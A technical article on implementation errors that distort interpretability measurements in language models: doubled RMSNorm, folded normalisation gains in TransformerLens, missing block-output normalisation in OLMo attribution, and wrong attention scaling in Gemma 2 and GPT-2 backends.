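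Even for Qwen2.5-3B, where the top token was wrong 84 per cent of the time, the distorted logits had a correlation of 0.956 with the correct ones. A correlation over the whole vocabulary mostly reflects the thousands of tokens that have no chance of coming first, whereas the prediction depends on small differences among a few leading candidates. A researcher who checked only the correlation might have accepted the extraction.

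The same amount of distortion can also have very different effects on the top token. The two versions of Qwen2.5-3B have almost identical correlations, at 0.956 and 0.954, but the top token matched in 16 per cent of cases for the base version and 56 per cent for the instruction-tuned one. This is probably because the tuned version's leading token was further ahead of its rivals, so a similar disturbance displaced it less often. The Qwen models as a group fared much worse than Llama and Mistral. Their gains may be more unequal, which would lead to worse results according to the formula, but Ruscio and Thompson do not report how widely the gains vary.

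### The conclusion they withdrew

The second normalisation distorted every quantity computed from the final state: the rank of the correct token, its margin over its strongest rival, the components along both tokens' directions, the average preference for particular tokens, and the outcomes of the edits. The intermediate states were unaffected because they were raw and needed only one normalisation. But the final logits determine whether an answer is selected, so errors in them can change which items a study counts as readable but unselected.

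The submitted version divided the models into two groups. It claimed that strengthening the right answer was enough in "answer-limited" models, while in "alternative-limited" models the wrong answer stayed ahead regardless. Qwen2.5-3B was an extreme case, since setting the answer's support almost never changed which token it selected. In the revised version, the same kind of edit succeeds in 90.7 per cent of that model's failures, much as in the other seven models. Qwen2.5-3B also had the lowest top-token agreement of the eight.

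Ruscio and Thompson withdrew the division and replaced it with a calculation for each failure. Let $u_a$ be the unit vector along the correct token's unembedding vector $w_a$, $\pi_a$ the state's component along it before the edit, and $T$ the target value. Setting the component to $T$ gives the correct token a logit of $T\lVert w_a\rVert$. It also shifts the rival's logit $z_b$, because the rival's unembedding vector $w_b$ is not perpendicular to $u_a$. The rival's remaining lead is

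$$e = z_b + (T - \pi_a)\,(u_a \cdot w_b) - T\lVert w_a \rVert.$$

If $e$ is positive, the edit cannot put the correct token first. In the eight main models, $e$ was positive in 7.3 to 16.4 per cent of failures. The calculation follows from the algebra of the edit, so its success does not independently confirm why the model made the original error.

The new results vary between models, even within one family. Strengthening the answer is insufficient for failures with a positive $e$. Among the Qwen3 models, these made up 50.7 per cent of failures at 0.6 billion parameters, the smallest size, and 14.3 per cent at 14 billion.

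The paper's central claim still holds, as all thirteen models have failures in which the correct token is readable but not selected. The average final state also still tends to favour the wrong token that the model chose, and did so in 66.9 to 82.1 per cent of failures in the eight main models. This preference still correlates with how common a token is. Some comparisons between subgroups in those models remain provisional for an unrelated reason. The code matched records by question text, so a repeated question could receive another record's label.

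### What the error can explain

The reconstruction test compares one normalisation pass with two, so the drop in top-token agreement is due to the second normalisation. The withdrawn conclusion is harder to attribute to a single cause, because Ruscio and Thompson list five changes to their implementation, including the normalisation, and they also changed the prompts and the set of items they edited. They say they cannot attribute the new result in Qwen2.5-3B to the extraction error alone.

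Another change could directly affect that result. The submitted code edited a state before normalising it, whereas the revised code edits it afterwards. Normalising after the edit divides the state by a new root mean square and multiplies it by the gains, so the answer's component no longer has the value the researcher set. The submitted version also tested the edits on a mixture of failures and other items, and did not require the first token to contain a letter or digit.

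The double normalisation does not explain some of the remaining differences between the two versions well. The submitted version summed each component's contributions and located the source of the answer's support in the late layers. The revised version copies activations from a successful run into a failing one, lets the network continue, and finds that middle layers can also supply the support. Ruscio and Thompson attribute this change to the new procedure. A stricter answer checker, which no longer accepts an empty answer as correct, changed the labels of 10 to 16 of the 500 answers per model. The revised version also averages the final state over all the questions instead of only the failures, but the preference for the chosen wrong token appears with either set.

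Rerunning the revised pipeline with only the second normalisation restored would show how much of the withdrawn division came from this error. Ruscio and Thompson made that comparison for the reconstructed logits but not for the edits.

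## Normalisation gains folded into weights or left out of attribution

Normalising a state twice multiplies it by the gain twice. A single normalisation can have the same effect if the library has already folded the gain into the next weight matrix, as TransformerLens's older interface does by default. In models that normalise each block's output, attribution code can make the opposite mistake by adding up the contributions of attention heads without applying that normalisation.

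### What folding preserves and what it changes

Let $\hat{x}$ be a vector after the normalisation layer's division, $g$ the layer's gains, and $W$ the matrix that reads the result. Then

$$W(g \odot \hat{x}) = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(g))\,\hat{x},$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(g)$ has the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Folding replaces $W$ with $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ once, at loading time, by multiplying each column of $W$ by the matching gain ($1+w$ for a model that stores $w$). The normalisation layer then only has to divide. A LayerNorm bias $b$ can move as well. If the next layer has a bias $c$, then

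$$W(g \odot \hat{x} + b) + c = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(g))\,\hat{x} + (Wb + c),$$

so the new bias is $Wb + c$.

If the gains are (2, 10), the unembedding weights might be (3, 1) for "guilt" and (1, 2) for "door". A state that is (1.4, 0.2) after normalisation's division step becomes (2.8, 2) after the gains, with logits of 10.4 for "guilt" and 6.8 for "door". Folding the gains into the unembedding changes the weights to (6, 10) for "guilt" and (2, 20) for "door", which give the same logits when multiplied by (1.4, 0.2).

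The original and folded weights give different word scores for a vector that never passed through the normalisation layer. For a concept vector of (1, 0.5), the original weights give 3.5 for "guilt" and 2 for "door", while the folded weights give 11 and 12. The same line of code therefore ranks "guilt" first with the original weights and "door" first with the folded weights, although the two models make identical predictions on every text.

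Folding leaves the residual stream, queries, keys, values and logits unchanged, but a hook on the normalisation layer's output then returns $\hat{x}$ instead of $g \odot \hat{x}$. Folding also changes the angles between rows of the matrix. For example, the cosine between the weights for "guilt" and "door" rises from 0.71 to 0.90.

The model's outputs depend on the gains $g$ and the weights $W$ only through the product $W\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of $W$ would leave every prediction the same but change any analysis that uses $W$ alone.

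### TransformerLens's processed and raw weights

The older interface applies four kinds of processing by default, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), an annotated copy of its source code.

| Option | What it does | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | moves the gains and biases of normalisation layers into the matrices that follow | all predictions and the residual stream | those matrices, and the normalisation layers' outputs |
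| `center_writing_weights` | subtracts the mean from every vector that the embeddings and blocks write to the residual stream | predictions of LayerNorm models | the residual stream |
| `center_unembed` | subtracts the average logit from every logit | probabilities | logits and the unembedding |
| `fold_value_biases` | moves the bias of each head's value vectors into the attention block's output bias | the block's output | value vectors and the outputs of single heads |

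Of these, centring the writing weights matters most to someone who compares activations, because it changes the residual stream itself. A stream vector of (1, 2, 6) becomes (−2, −1, 3), which changes its length and its cosine similarity to other vectors. LayerNorm models still make the same predictions because each LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so the same centring would change the model's predictions. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13), but the centred vector (−0.5, 0.5) into (−1, 1). The library's folding function can also centre the matrices that read from the stream, an option that users should disable for RMSNorm, according to its documentation.

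Moving the value biases changes each head's measured contribution. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a constant bias in its values adds the same constant to its output whatever the head attends to. After the move, this constant belongs to the block as a whole instead of to the head.

The library sometimes overrides the user's request. It does not fold gains for the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 2 or for mixture-of-experts models, which route each token to a few of many MLPs. It also leaves the unembedding uncentred in models that squash their logits towards a maximum, because subtracting a constant before the squashing would change the probabilities. The loader prints a warning in each case. A researcher who misses it could load Llama and OLMo 2 with the same command, multiply a concept vector by each model's unembedding, and compare a product that includes the gains with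 one that doesn't.

The function `from_pretrained_no_processing` turns off all four options, and the library recommends it for 16-bit weights. Folding multiplies each weight by a gain, and rounding the product to bfloat16 can change it by up to 0.4 per cent.

TransformerLens has deprecated the older loading function in favour of TransformerBridge, which keeps the raw weights by default. This removes one source of confusion for new projects, but if a researcher moves an existing script to the new interface without compatibility mode, multiplying a concept vector by the unembedding will no longer include the gains. The resulting array will have the same shape as before, so a shape check won't catch the change.

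### The vocabulary readout of a concept vector

For each of twelve emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues listed the five words it most promotes. For "guilty", these were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed". They did not say whether they had normalised the vectors first. Hollowell took their description to mean the plain product of the vector and the unembedding, and computed it for Gemma 2 27B at layer 31 using the raw weights.

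His direct readout was noisier than Claude's but often recognisable. The top five tokens for "nervous" were all forms of "anxiety" or "nervous", and those for "proud" were all forms of "proud" or the related "beaming". For "guilty", the top token was "guilt", but the other four had no evident connection to the emotion. One of them was "irée", a French word ending. The lists for "inspired", "loving" and "calm" were less consistent than those for anger, fear and sadness.

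Passing the vectors through the final RMSNorm first removed "guilt" from the top five for "guilty". It also filled the list for "sad" with word fragments and put unrelated fragments at the top of the lists for "afraid" and "surprised". The list for "angry" stayed clean, and the list for "calm" arguably improved.

Hollowell warns that anyone who repeats the plain product with TransformerLens's default processing will include the final normalisation without noticing. Strictly, the folded matrix contains only the gains and not the division. But dividing a vector by its root mean square multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, so the ranking of the words is the same as with the full normalisation. For a concept vector $v$, the possible combinations are:

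| Multiplied by the unembedding | Raw unembedding | Folded unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| $v$ itself | direct readout | same ranking as the normalised readout |
| $v$ after division only | same ranking as the direct readout | normalised readout |
| $v$ after division and gains | normalised readout | wrong: the gains count twice |

To get the normalised readout, a researcher can pass the vector through the loaded model's own final normalisation layer. This works with folded or unfolded weights, because a folded model's layer only divides and its unembedding already contains the gains. Combining gains from the original weights file with the unembedding from a folded model applies the gains twice.

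### Why large gains disturb a difference between means

Hollowell attributes the poorer word lists to Gemma 2 27B's large final normalisation gains, which reach about 82. He argues that the ordinary variation in a full residual state limits the effect of these gains, but a difference-of-means vector lacks that variation, so unrelated directions can dominate.

Suppose, for example, that there are three coordinates with gains 1, 82 and 1, and that the normalised coordinates are the logits for "guilt", an unrelated fragment and "the". The emotion vector (3, 0.1, 0) points almost entirely towards "guilt", with a little noise in the high-gain coordinate. The direct readout gives 3 for "guilt" and 0.1 for the fragment. The normalised readout gives 1.73 for "guilt" and 4.73 for the fragment, which now ranks first because the gain of 82 amplifies the noise.

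Adding a large component that all texts share makes the full state (3, 0.1, 500). The normalised logits are then about 0.01 for "guilt", 0.03 for the fragment and 1.73 for "the". The noise still outweighs the emotion, but both are negligible beside the shared component, which determines the top word. Subtracting the overall mean to obtain a concept vector removes the shared component, leaving only the emotion and the noise to determine the top word.

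The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The gains weight the emotion and the noise in the same proportion whether or not the shared component is present. If someone added the emotion vector to a state just before the final normalisation, the model would apply those gains to it. Let $w_t$ be the unembedding weights for token $t$, $z_t$ its logit, $x$ the state and $d$ the number of coordinates. To a first approximation, adding a small multiple $\alpha v$ changes the logit by

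$$\Delta z_t \approx \frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\, w_t \cdot (g \odot v) \;-\; \frac{\alpha\,(x \cdot v)}{d\,\mathrm{rms}(x)^2}\, z_t.$$

The first term contains the gains, and the second rescales the existing logits. A readout of which words the vector would promote should therefore include the gains. For the same reason, TransformerLens warns that token directions taken from the unembedding without folding can be misleading. Hollowell's direct readout instead shows which rows of the released unembedding the vector points along, which depends on how training divided the scale between the gains and the matrix.

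He prefers it because the word lists make more sense. That is a reasonable criterion for a descriptive table, and the many on-topic words would be surprising if the raw rows were meaningless. But sensible word lists do not show that the vector would raise the probability of "guilt".

### The depth at which emotion words become readable

Hollowell does apply the final normalisation to the same vectors when he looks for the layer at which an emotion's own word becomes readable. He reasoned that leaving it out would skip a step between the residual stream and the logits. He measured the median rank of the 171 words at every layer and set the onset at the first layer where that median fell below 10,000, roughly the top 4 per cent of the vocabulary.

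The median rank fell from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23, so the onset was layer 23. The pattern of cosines between emotions, which is measured without the unembedding, also changes quickly around these layers. Word frequency did not account for the onset. It explained about 2 per cent of the variation between emotions when Hollowell required a rank below 1,000, and about 7 per cent when he required a rank below 100.

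Using one fixed set of gains for all layers makes comparisons within a model fairly safe, although the gains can still amplify noise more at some layers than at others. Comparisons between models are less safe because each model has its own final gains. In his later study of six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell found that the median emotion word was in the top 10,000 at layer 0 in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, but only from layer 23 in the 27-billion-parameter ones. The lens may contribute to this difference, and repeating the measurement with the direct readout at every layer would show how much it does.

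### Models that normalise a block's output

Folding works when a matrix reads the normalised vector. Some models also, or only, normalise what a block has produced, just before adding it to the residual stream. The attention step then takes one of these forms:

| Models | Attention step |
|---|---|
| Llama | $\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ |
| Gemma 2 | $\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)))$ |
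| OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | $\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Norm}(\mathrm{Attn}(x))$ |
| many older masked language models | $\tilde{x} = \mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$ |

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) analyses models that normalise the sum of the residual stream and the block's output. OLMo normalises only the block's output, so the stream stays unnormalised.

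In OLMo 2, an addition follows the normalisation, so there is no next matrix to absorb the gains. Moving them backwards into the attention block's output matrix does not work either, because the normalisation layer would then compute its root mean square from a vector that already included the gains. TransformerLens therefore does not fold the gains in OLMo 2.

The same normalisation complicates attribution to single heads. An attention block's raw output is the sum of its heads' outputs, $o_1 + \dots + o_H$, and in a Llama model each $o_h$ goes into the residual stream unchanged. In OLMo, head $h$ contributes

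$$\frac{g}{\mathrm{rms}(o_1 + \dots + o_H)} \odot o_h.$$

All heads share one divisor, which depends on their sum. At a given token this divisor is a fixed number, so the heads' contributions add up exactly to what the block writes. This approach predates OLMo. *GlobEnc* (2022) credits Kobayashi and colleagues with splitting a LayerNorm's output into one term per component in 2021. Each term is the component minus its own mean, divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum and multiplied by the gain.

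Suppose two heads output (4, 8) and (2, 0), and all gains are 1. Their sum is (6, 8), which has a root mean square of 7.07. Dividing by this reduces the first coordinate of the heads' outputs from 4 and 2 to 0.57 and 0.28, which are the values the block writes. Code that skips the normalisation overestimates both by a factor of about seven. The heads keep their relative importance within this block because the gains are equal, but another layer may have a different divisor, which would make comparisons between layers wrong.

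### A decomposition three times too large

This error occurred in the first version of the code for *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). The paper measures how much individual heads and MLP blocks of OLMo 3 contribute to a direction associated with refusing harmful requests. These contributions plus the embedding's should equal what the model wrote along that direction, but the code left out the output normalisation and the sum came to 3.05 times the true value. Including the gain and divisor at each layer brought the ratio to 0.9999.

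Llama 3.1, which adds raw block outputs to the residual stream, gave 1.0008 without any correction. This supports the explanation, because a general fault in the decomposition would probably have shown up in Llama too.

The code's check accepted any sum of at least 90 per cent of the true value, so a sum 3.05 times the true value passed. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a companion paper by the same researcher, adds an upper limit of 110 per cent. It also reports that the MLP blocks' share of the contribution rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the correction. If each share is a fraction of the total from the same version of the code, the faulty code had inflated the MLP contributions by a factor of about 1.8 and everything else by about 3.8. Dividing every contribution by 3.05 would have fixed the total but left the MLP share at 0.23.

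The threefold excess comes from one model and one direction, though the companion paper presents it as a feature of all models that normalise block outputs. The formula gives no reason to expect the same factor elsewhere, because the excess depends on how the root mean square of the raw output compares with the gains. In a model with large gains and small raw outputs, the sum would be too small.

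The study's main causal result was identical in the runs with and without the correction. It came from activation patching, which copies activations from one request's run into another's and lets the model continue. The model applies its own normalisation as it continues, so the analysis code does not need to reproduce it.

A sum of 0.9999 shows that the contributions account for what the model wrote, but an individual contribution may not predict the effect of removing its head, because removal also changes the shared divisor. In the example with two heads, the second contributes 0.28 along the first coordinate, but removing it lowers the block's output there by only 0.22, from 0.85 to 0.63. Baroni and colleagues confirmed that normalisation causes this kind of gap at the final layer of GPT-2 Small. The discrepancy between estimated and actual effects was about 49 per cent in the original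 model, 58 per cent in a control model retrained with LayerNorm, and zero in a model retrained to work without it.

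## Wrong scaling of attention scores

An error in the attention scale changes how a head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. The scale is usually one over the square root of the head dimension, but Gemma 2 27B and some GPT-2 models use a different scale. Hugging Face's software and llama.cpp have both run models with the wrong scale without raising an exception.

### The scale as a temperature

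Let $s_j$ be the correct score of token $j$ for the current query, with the scale already applied, and let $p_j$ be the attention weight that the softmax gives it. If faulty code makes every score $c$ times too large, the weights become

$$p'_j = \frac{e^{c s_j}}{\sum_k e^{c s_k}} = \frac{p_j^{\,c}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,c}}.$$

Multiplying the attention scores by a factor $c$ above 1 concentrates the head's attention on the tokens with the highest scores, while a positive $c$ below 1 spreads it more evenly. The ranking of the tokens by attention weight does not change. Sampling text at a temperature of $1/c$ has the same effect on next-token probabilities.

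With two tokens, the attention weights depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring token a weight of 0.731. Hugging Face's configuration file for Gemma 2 9B once contained 224 instead of 256, so the code divided the scores by $\sqrt{224}$ rather than $\sqrt{256} = 16$. This made the scores $\sqrt{256/224} \approx 1.069$ times too large and raised the weight to 0.744. Omitting the division would make the scores 16 times too large and reduce the other token's weight to about one in nine million.

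For two tokens, the 9B error changes a weight by at most about 0.015, whatever the gap between their scores. The effect can be much larger in a long text, where one strong match shares the attention with many weak ones. If one token's score is 6.9 higher than the scores of 1,000 others, its weight is 0.50, and the 9B error raises it to 0.62.

| Error | Scores multiplied by | Weight with two tokens, gap of 1 | Weight against 1,000 tokens, gap of 6.9 |
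|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.731 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B: 224 instead of 256 | 1.069 | 0.744 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B: 128 instead of 144 | 1.061 | 0.743 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B: no scale | 16 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 9B: scale applied twice | 0.0625 | 0.516 | 0.002 |

### Why the head dimension is not enough

In many transformers, the heads divide the model's width equally. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so each head has a dimension of 64. Computing the scale from the head dimension therefore gives the same result as computing it from the width divided by the number of heads.

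In Gemma 2, the head dimension isn't the width divided by the number of query heads. Google's *Gemma explained* gives the 9B model 16 query heads of dimension 256, a total of 4,096, but a width of 3,584. The 27B model has 32 query heads of dimension 128, also 4,096 in total, and a width of 4,608. The two formulas therefore give different results, and neither is right for every model size.

| Model | Width | Query heads | Head dimension | Width / heads | Correct number under the root |
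|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 256 | 288 | 256 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 16 | 256 | 224 | 256 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 32 | 128 | 144 | 144 |

Google's Gemma library, documented in *gm.nn.Attention*, takes the head dimension and `query_pre_attn_scalar` as separate arguments. In Hugging Face's configuration files, `query_pre_attn_scalar` is the number whose square root divides the attention scores, and a research pipeline has to copy it instead of computing it.

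Settings with similar names can hold different numbers for the same attention scaling. For Gemma 2 9B, `query_pre_attn_scalar` in Hugging Face's configuration is 256, the square of the number that scores are divided by. TransformerLens's `attn_scale` is the divisor itself and should be 16, while llama.cpp's `f_attention_scale` is the multiplier, 0.0625. Copying 256 into `attn_scale` would make every score 16 times too small.

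Scaling errors can also come from misleading documentation. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page describes the option `scale_attn_weights` as dividing by the square root of `d_model`, which normally means the model's width. The code, reproduced in *Update modeling_gpt2.py*, divides by the square root of the head dimension. Anyone who reimplemented the smallest GPT-2 from the description would divide by 27.7 instead of 8, making the scores about 3.5 times too small.

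Some models change the scale from layer to layer. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), an annotated copy of its attention code, has an option that also divides the scores by the layer number, counting from 1. A comment in the code attributes this to Stanford's Mistral models, a set of GPT-2 models unrelated to the company Mistral AI. The same file has an option for models that don't scale the scores, which sets the divisor to 1.

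Gemma 3n seems to apply the softmax directly to the dot products, according to pccx's *Gemma 3N*, a set of notes from a hardware project. Code that added the usual division would make the model's attention too even.

The right scale can depend on the length of the text. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies models that multiply the scores by a factor that grows slowly with length. Without this factor, attention becomes more uniform as the text gets longer, and the tokens' vectors cluster together. The paper's mathematical model is simplified, but it suggests that a scale that is far too small would raise the cosine similarity between tokens, whatever they mean.

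### Soft-capped scores

Gemma 2 also limits its attention scores. After scaling, it replaces each score $s$ with

$$50 \tanh(s/50),$$

which stays between −50 and 50. Researchers call this soft-capping. Small scores barely change, while large ones move closer together. Scores of 10 and 9 become 9.87 and 8.90, so a gap of 1 shrinks to 0.96. Scores of 50 and 40 become 38.1 and 33.2, so a gap of 10 shrinks to 4.9. Leaving out the cap therefore makes attention too sharp, but the difference is large only for heads with large scores.

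Gemma 2 9B divides each dot product by 16 before applying the cap, so a dot product of 160 becomes 10 after scaling and 9.87 after the cap. If the code applied the cap first, it would reduce 160 to 49.8, and dividing by 16 would then give 3.1.

The model caps its final logits in the same way, with 30 in place of 50. The cap preserves their order, so a logit lens that omits it still ranks the tokens correctly but gets the probabilities wrong. For example, the cap reduces logits of 25 and 20 to 20.5 and 17.5. If these were the only two tokens, the leading token's probability would fall from 0.993 to 0.95.

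Soft-capping caused problems with fast attention software. PyTorch's built-in attention function, SDPA (scaled dot-product attention), and the FlashAttention library take queries, keys and values and return the finished output, so the caller cannot cap the scores in between unless the function has an option for it. This is probably why llama.cpp disabled its own flash attention for Gemma 2 in the same change that added the cap. In *Default attention to eager implementation* on Hugging Face, lysandre attributed most of the problems with Gemma 2 to SDPA or FlashAttention being on by default, and proposed switching the 27B model to "eager" attention, the plain implementation that computes the scores step by step. The switch does not correct a wrong number in the configuration file, because the eager code reads the same file.

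### How the Gemma 2 scale went wrong

*Add attention and final logit soft-capping, update scaling factor to Gemma2* (abetlen, 2024) added soft-capping to llama.cpp at the end of June. The change briefly included a custom scale for Gemma 2, then replaced it with a computed one. By mid-July, llama.cpp was computing the scale from the width divided by the number of heads, which gave the correct value of 144 for the 27B model but an incorrect 224 for the 9B model.

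llama.cpp's conversion script also contained a check that raised an exception unless the configured number equalled the width divided by the number of heads. For Gemma 2 9B, the check accepted the wrong value, 224, and would have rejected the right one, 256.

The correction came from Google's own PyTorch code for Gemma. In *9B - query_pre_attn_scalar = 256 not 224*, danielhanchen cited a change to that code and proposed the new value for the model's configuration on Hugging Face, which a maintainer merged. On 14 July, *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors* (Gerganov and Han, 2024) removed the faulty check from llama.cpp. The 9B model now used the head dimension, and the 27B model kept the width divided by the number of heads.

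At some point after July 2024, llama.cpp's developers put the 2B, 9B and 27B models under a single scaling rule that used the head dimension. For the 27B model, this meant 128 instead of 144, which made its attention scores about 6 per cent too large. A comment above the rule still cited Google's correction for the 9B model. Another fix, *gemma : more consistent attention scaling for v2 and v3*, restored 144. llama.cpp's code for Gemma 3 already correctly treated that generation's 27B model as an exception.

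Correcting the original file does not correct its copies. In *Fix query_pre_attn_scalar value*, Dampfinchen separately proposed the value 256 for a fine-tuned version of the 9B model. In *query_pre_attn_scalar = 224?*, AlexHung29629 questioned the value in another copy by pointing to Google's corrected file. The documentation for the Gemma 2 configuration in EasyDeL, a separate library for training and running models, lists 224 as the default. A researcher who loads a derivative of Gemma 2 9B therefore needs to check that model's own configuration.

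The correct values also look inconsistent, because the 9B and 27B models use different settings. Ecosyste.ms' *Issues*, a public index of software issues, includes one about this difference, labelled "bug". A programmer who removed the difference by applying one formula to both models would scale the attention scores incorrectly in one of them.

Such errors have continued to appear in llama.cpp. In July 2025, mitmul's *Fix kq_scale for the attention layers of PLaMo2* corrected the attention scale for the PLaMo2 model. That December, ggerganov's *models : fix the attn_factor for mistral3 graphs + improve consistency* corrected a related factor for Mistral 3.

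### How a small error reaches later layers

There is no mention of broken text in the 9B and 27B corrections, unlike in the reports of missing or doubled RMSNorm offsets. An error of 6 or 7 per cent could plausibly leave the text fluent, because each head still ranks the earlier tokens in the right order, most attention weights change only slightly, and the most likely next token often has a large enough lead to stay first. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that the scale is right.

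The activations still change. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose value vectors are (10, 0) and (0, 10), with a score gap of 1. The correct output is (7.31, 2.69), and with the 9B error it is (7.44, 2.56). The error moves the output by about 2.4 per cent of its length and slightly changes its direction. Gemma 2's normalisation of block outputs removes a uniform change in length but not a change in direction. Each later layer of the 42-layer model therefore receives a slightly different residual stream, and its attention block applies the wrong scale again.

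Averaging over hundreds of stories will not remove the effect of a wrong scale, because it makes every head too sharp on every text, whereas rounding noise would partly cancel because it pushes different activations in different directions. None of the corrections shows how far the wrong scale moves the final activations of Gemma 2 9B. Running the same texts with 224 and with 256 and comparing the activations layer by layer would test this directly.

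Wrong scaling can cause much larger errors in protein language models, which process sequences of amino acids instead of words. *Upload modeling_ankh.py with huggingface_hub* contains code for several such models, some of which scale the queries before passing them to the attention function. If the function then applies its default scale, the scores are divided twice. According to a comment in the file, when this happened in DPLM-150M, a model with 30 layers, the cosine similarity between the averaged embeddings from the faulty and correct runs was about −0.12, which means the two had almost nothing in common. The top prediction agreed only about 27 per cent of the time. The comment doesn't describe the test data.

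### GPT-2 options that faster attention ignored

Hugging Face's Transformers library offers several implementations of attention, called backends, which should all give the same result apart from rounding. For GPT-2, their results differed if the model used either of two options. `scale_attn_weights` determines whether the code divides the attention scores by the square root of the head dimension, and `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx` makes it also divide them by the layer number, counting from 1.

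The eager backend followed both options. The FlashAttention code added in Hugging Face's *Adding Flash Attention 2 Support for GPT2* didn't pass a scale, so FlashAttention used its default, one over the square root of the head dimension. The SDPA code that Hugging Face added later also omitted the scale, and neither backend raised an exception.

In 2026, Transformers' *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* corrected the fault, which a user had reported as issue 44380. The code now computes one combined scale when it builds the model, and passes that scale to every backend. The contributors also corrected Decision Transformer, which chooses actions and contains a copy of GPT-2's attention code, and added tests that compare the fast backends with the eager one.

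The size of the error depended on the option:

| Setting | Eager backend | SDPA or FlashAttention before the fix | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both options at their defaults | divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$ | divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$ | none |
| `scale_attn_weights` off | no division | divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$ | too small by $\sqrt{d_h}$, or 8 when $d_h = 64$ |
| `scale_attn_by_inverse_layer_idx` on | divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$ and the layer number | divides by $\sqrt{d_h}$ only | too large by the layer number |

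OpenAI's original GPT-2 models use the defaults, so the fault did not affect them. In a 12-layer model with layer-dependent scaling, the first layer's scores were correct, but the twelfth layer's were 12 times too large. If the scores of two tokens should have differed by 1, they differed by 12 instead, which raised the higher-scoring token's attention weight from 0.731 to 0.99999.

Stanford's Mistral models are the most likely to have been affected. Hugging Face's documentation links the layer-dependent option to that project, and TransformerLens gives interpretability researchers easy access to the models under the label "stanford-gpt2". TransformerLens's older interface computes the attention scores in its own code and includes the extra division, so studies that used it avoided the fault. The fault may have affected studies that took activations directly from Hugging Face's library with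 a fast backend.

Researchers could have used such a backend without choosing it, because SDPA became the default for users with a recent version of PyTorch when Hugging Face added it for GPT-2. A forum thread, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, suggests that this happened in version 4.42.0 of Transformers. The user there noticed changed outputs and restored the old ones by switching to eager attention. But only masked positions had changed, so the scaling fault was not the cause.

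Requesting the attention weights could hide the problem. SDPA doesn't return them, so the original code switched to the eager backend, with a warning, whenever a user asked for them. A researcher could then have plotted correct attention patterns but saved activations computed from wrong ones in a separate run that didn't request the weights. The FlashAttention code had a different flaw, which a researcher would be more likely to notice because it returned an array with a different shape, the heads' combined output, instead of the attention weights.

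### Which measurements are exposed

TransformerLens's attention code computes the queries, keys and values before it applies the scale, so a wrong scale leaves them correct in the first layer. The attention scores, the attention pattern, each head's output and the residual stream after the block are all wrong. From the second layer on, the queries, keys and values are wrong too, because the model computes them from the altered stream.

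A wrong scaling factor doesn't affect analyses that use only the weights. For example, some researchers multiply a head's query and key matrices together, without the scaling factor, to see which pairs of directions in the residual stream produce high attention scores.

The error affects attention patterns most directly. If a researcher counts a head as attending to a token when its weight exceeds 0.6, the 9B error could raise a weight from 0.50 to 0.62 and push the head over that threshold. It would also make heads look more selective generally. In a comparison between model sizes, an error that affects only the 9B model could look like an effect of size.

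Wrong scaling can distort attribution to single heads, because each head's output depends on its attention weights. The contributions would still add up to what the block wrote, since the faulty model did write those values, so the check that revealed the missing normalisation in OLMo 3 would pass. Activation patching does not avoid the error either, because the model still uses the wrong scale after the researcher has copied the activations in.

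Interpretability researchers use the affected Gemma models. Google's *Gemma Scope* provides sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These small networks split an activation into many separate features. A copy of the 9B model that still had 224 in its configuration would probably produce activations slightly different from those the autoencoders were trained on. Hollowell's second study also includes the 9B and 27B models, but it dates from 2026, well after the 9B configuration was corrected, and its results show no sign of a scaling error.

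None of the Gemma 2 or GPT-2 corrections lists an interpretability finding that changed as a result. An affected finding would be hard to recognise from a published paper, because readers would need to know the exact configuration file, library version and attention backend used. Agreement with Hugging Face's outputs would not have ruled out an error either, because Hugging Face's own configuration or backend caused the error in two of these cases.

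## Errors in importing weights and recorded activations

"Activation import" can mean importing a model's weights and activation function (the nonlinear function inside each MLP) into another codebase, or loading activations that someone recorded earlier. An error in importing the model changes what it computes, while an error in loading recorded activations leaves the model unchanged but mislabels correct values, for example with the wrong layer or token.

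### Exact and approximate GELU

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies the activation function to each resulting number and multiplies by a second matrix. Many transformers use GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), which multiplies a number $x$ by the probability $\Phi(x)$ that a standard normal variable falls below it. A common approximation replaces that probability with a formula based on the hyperbolic tangent:

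$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x) \approx \frac{x}{2}\left(1+\tanh\!\left[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\big(x+0.044715\,x^3\big)\right]\right).$$

PyTorch offers both versions of GELU through one function, which uses the exact one by default. If a model was trained with the approximation, a programmer who forgets to set that option will run it with the exact formula. The table compares the two versions and includes SiLU and ReLU, two other common activation functions.

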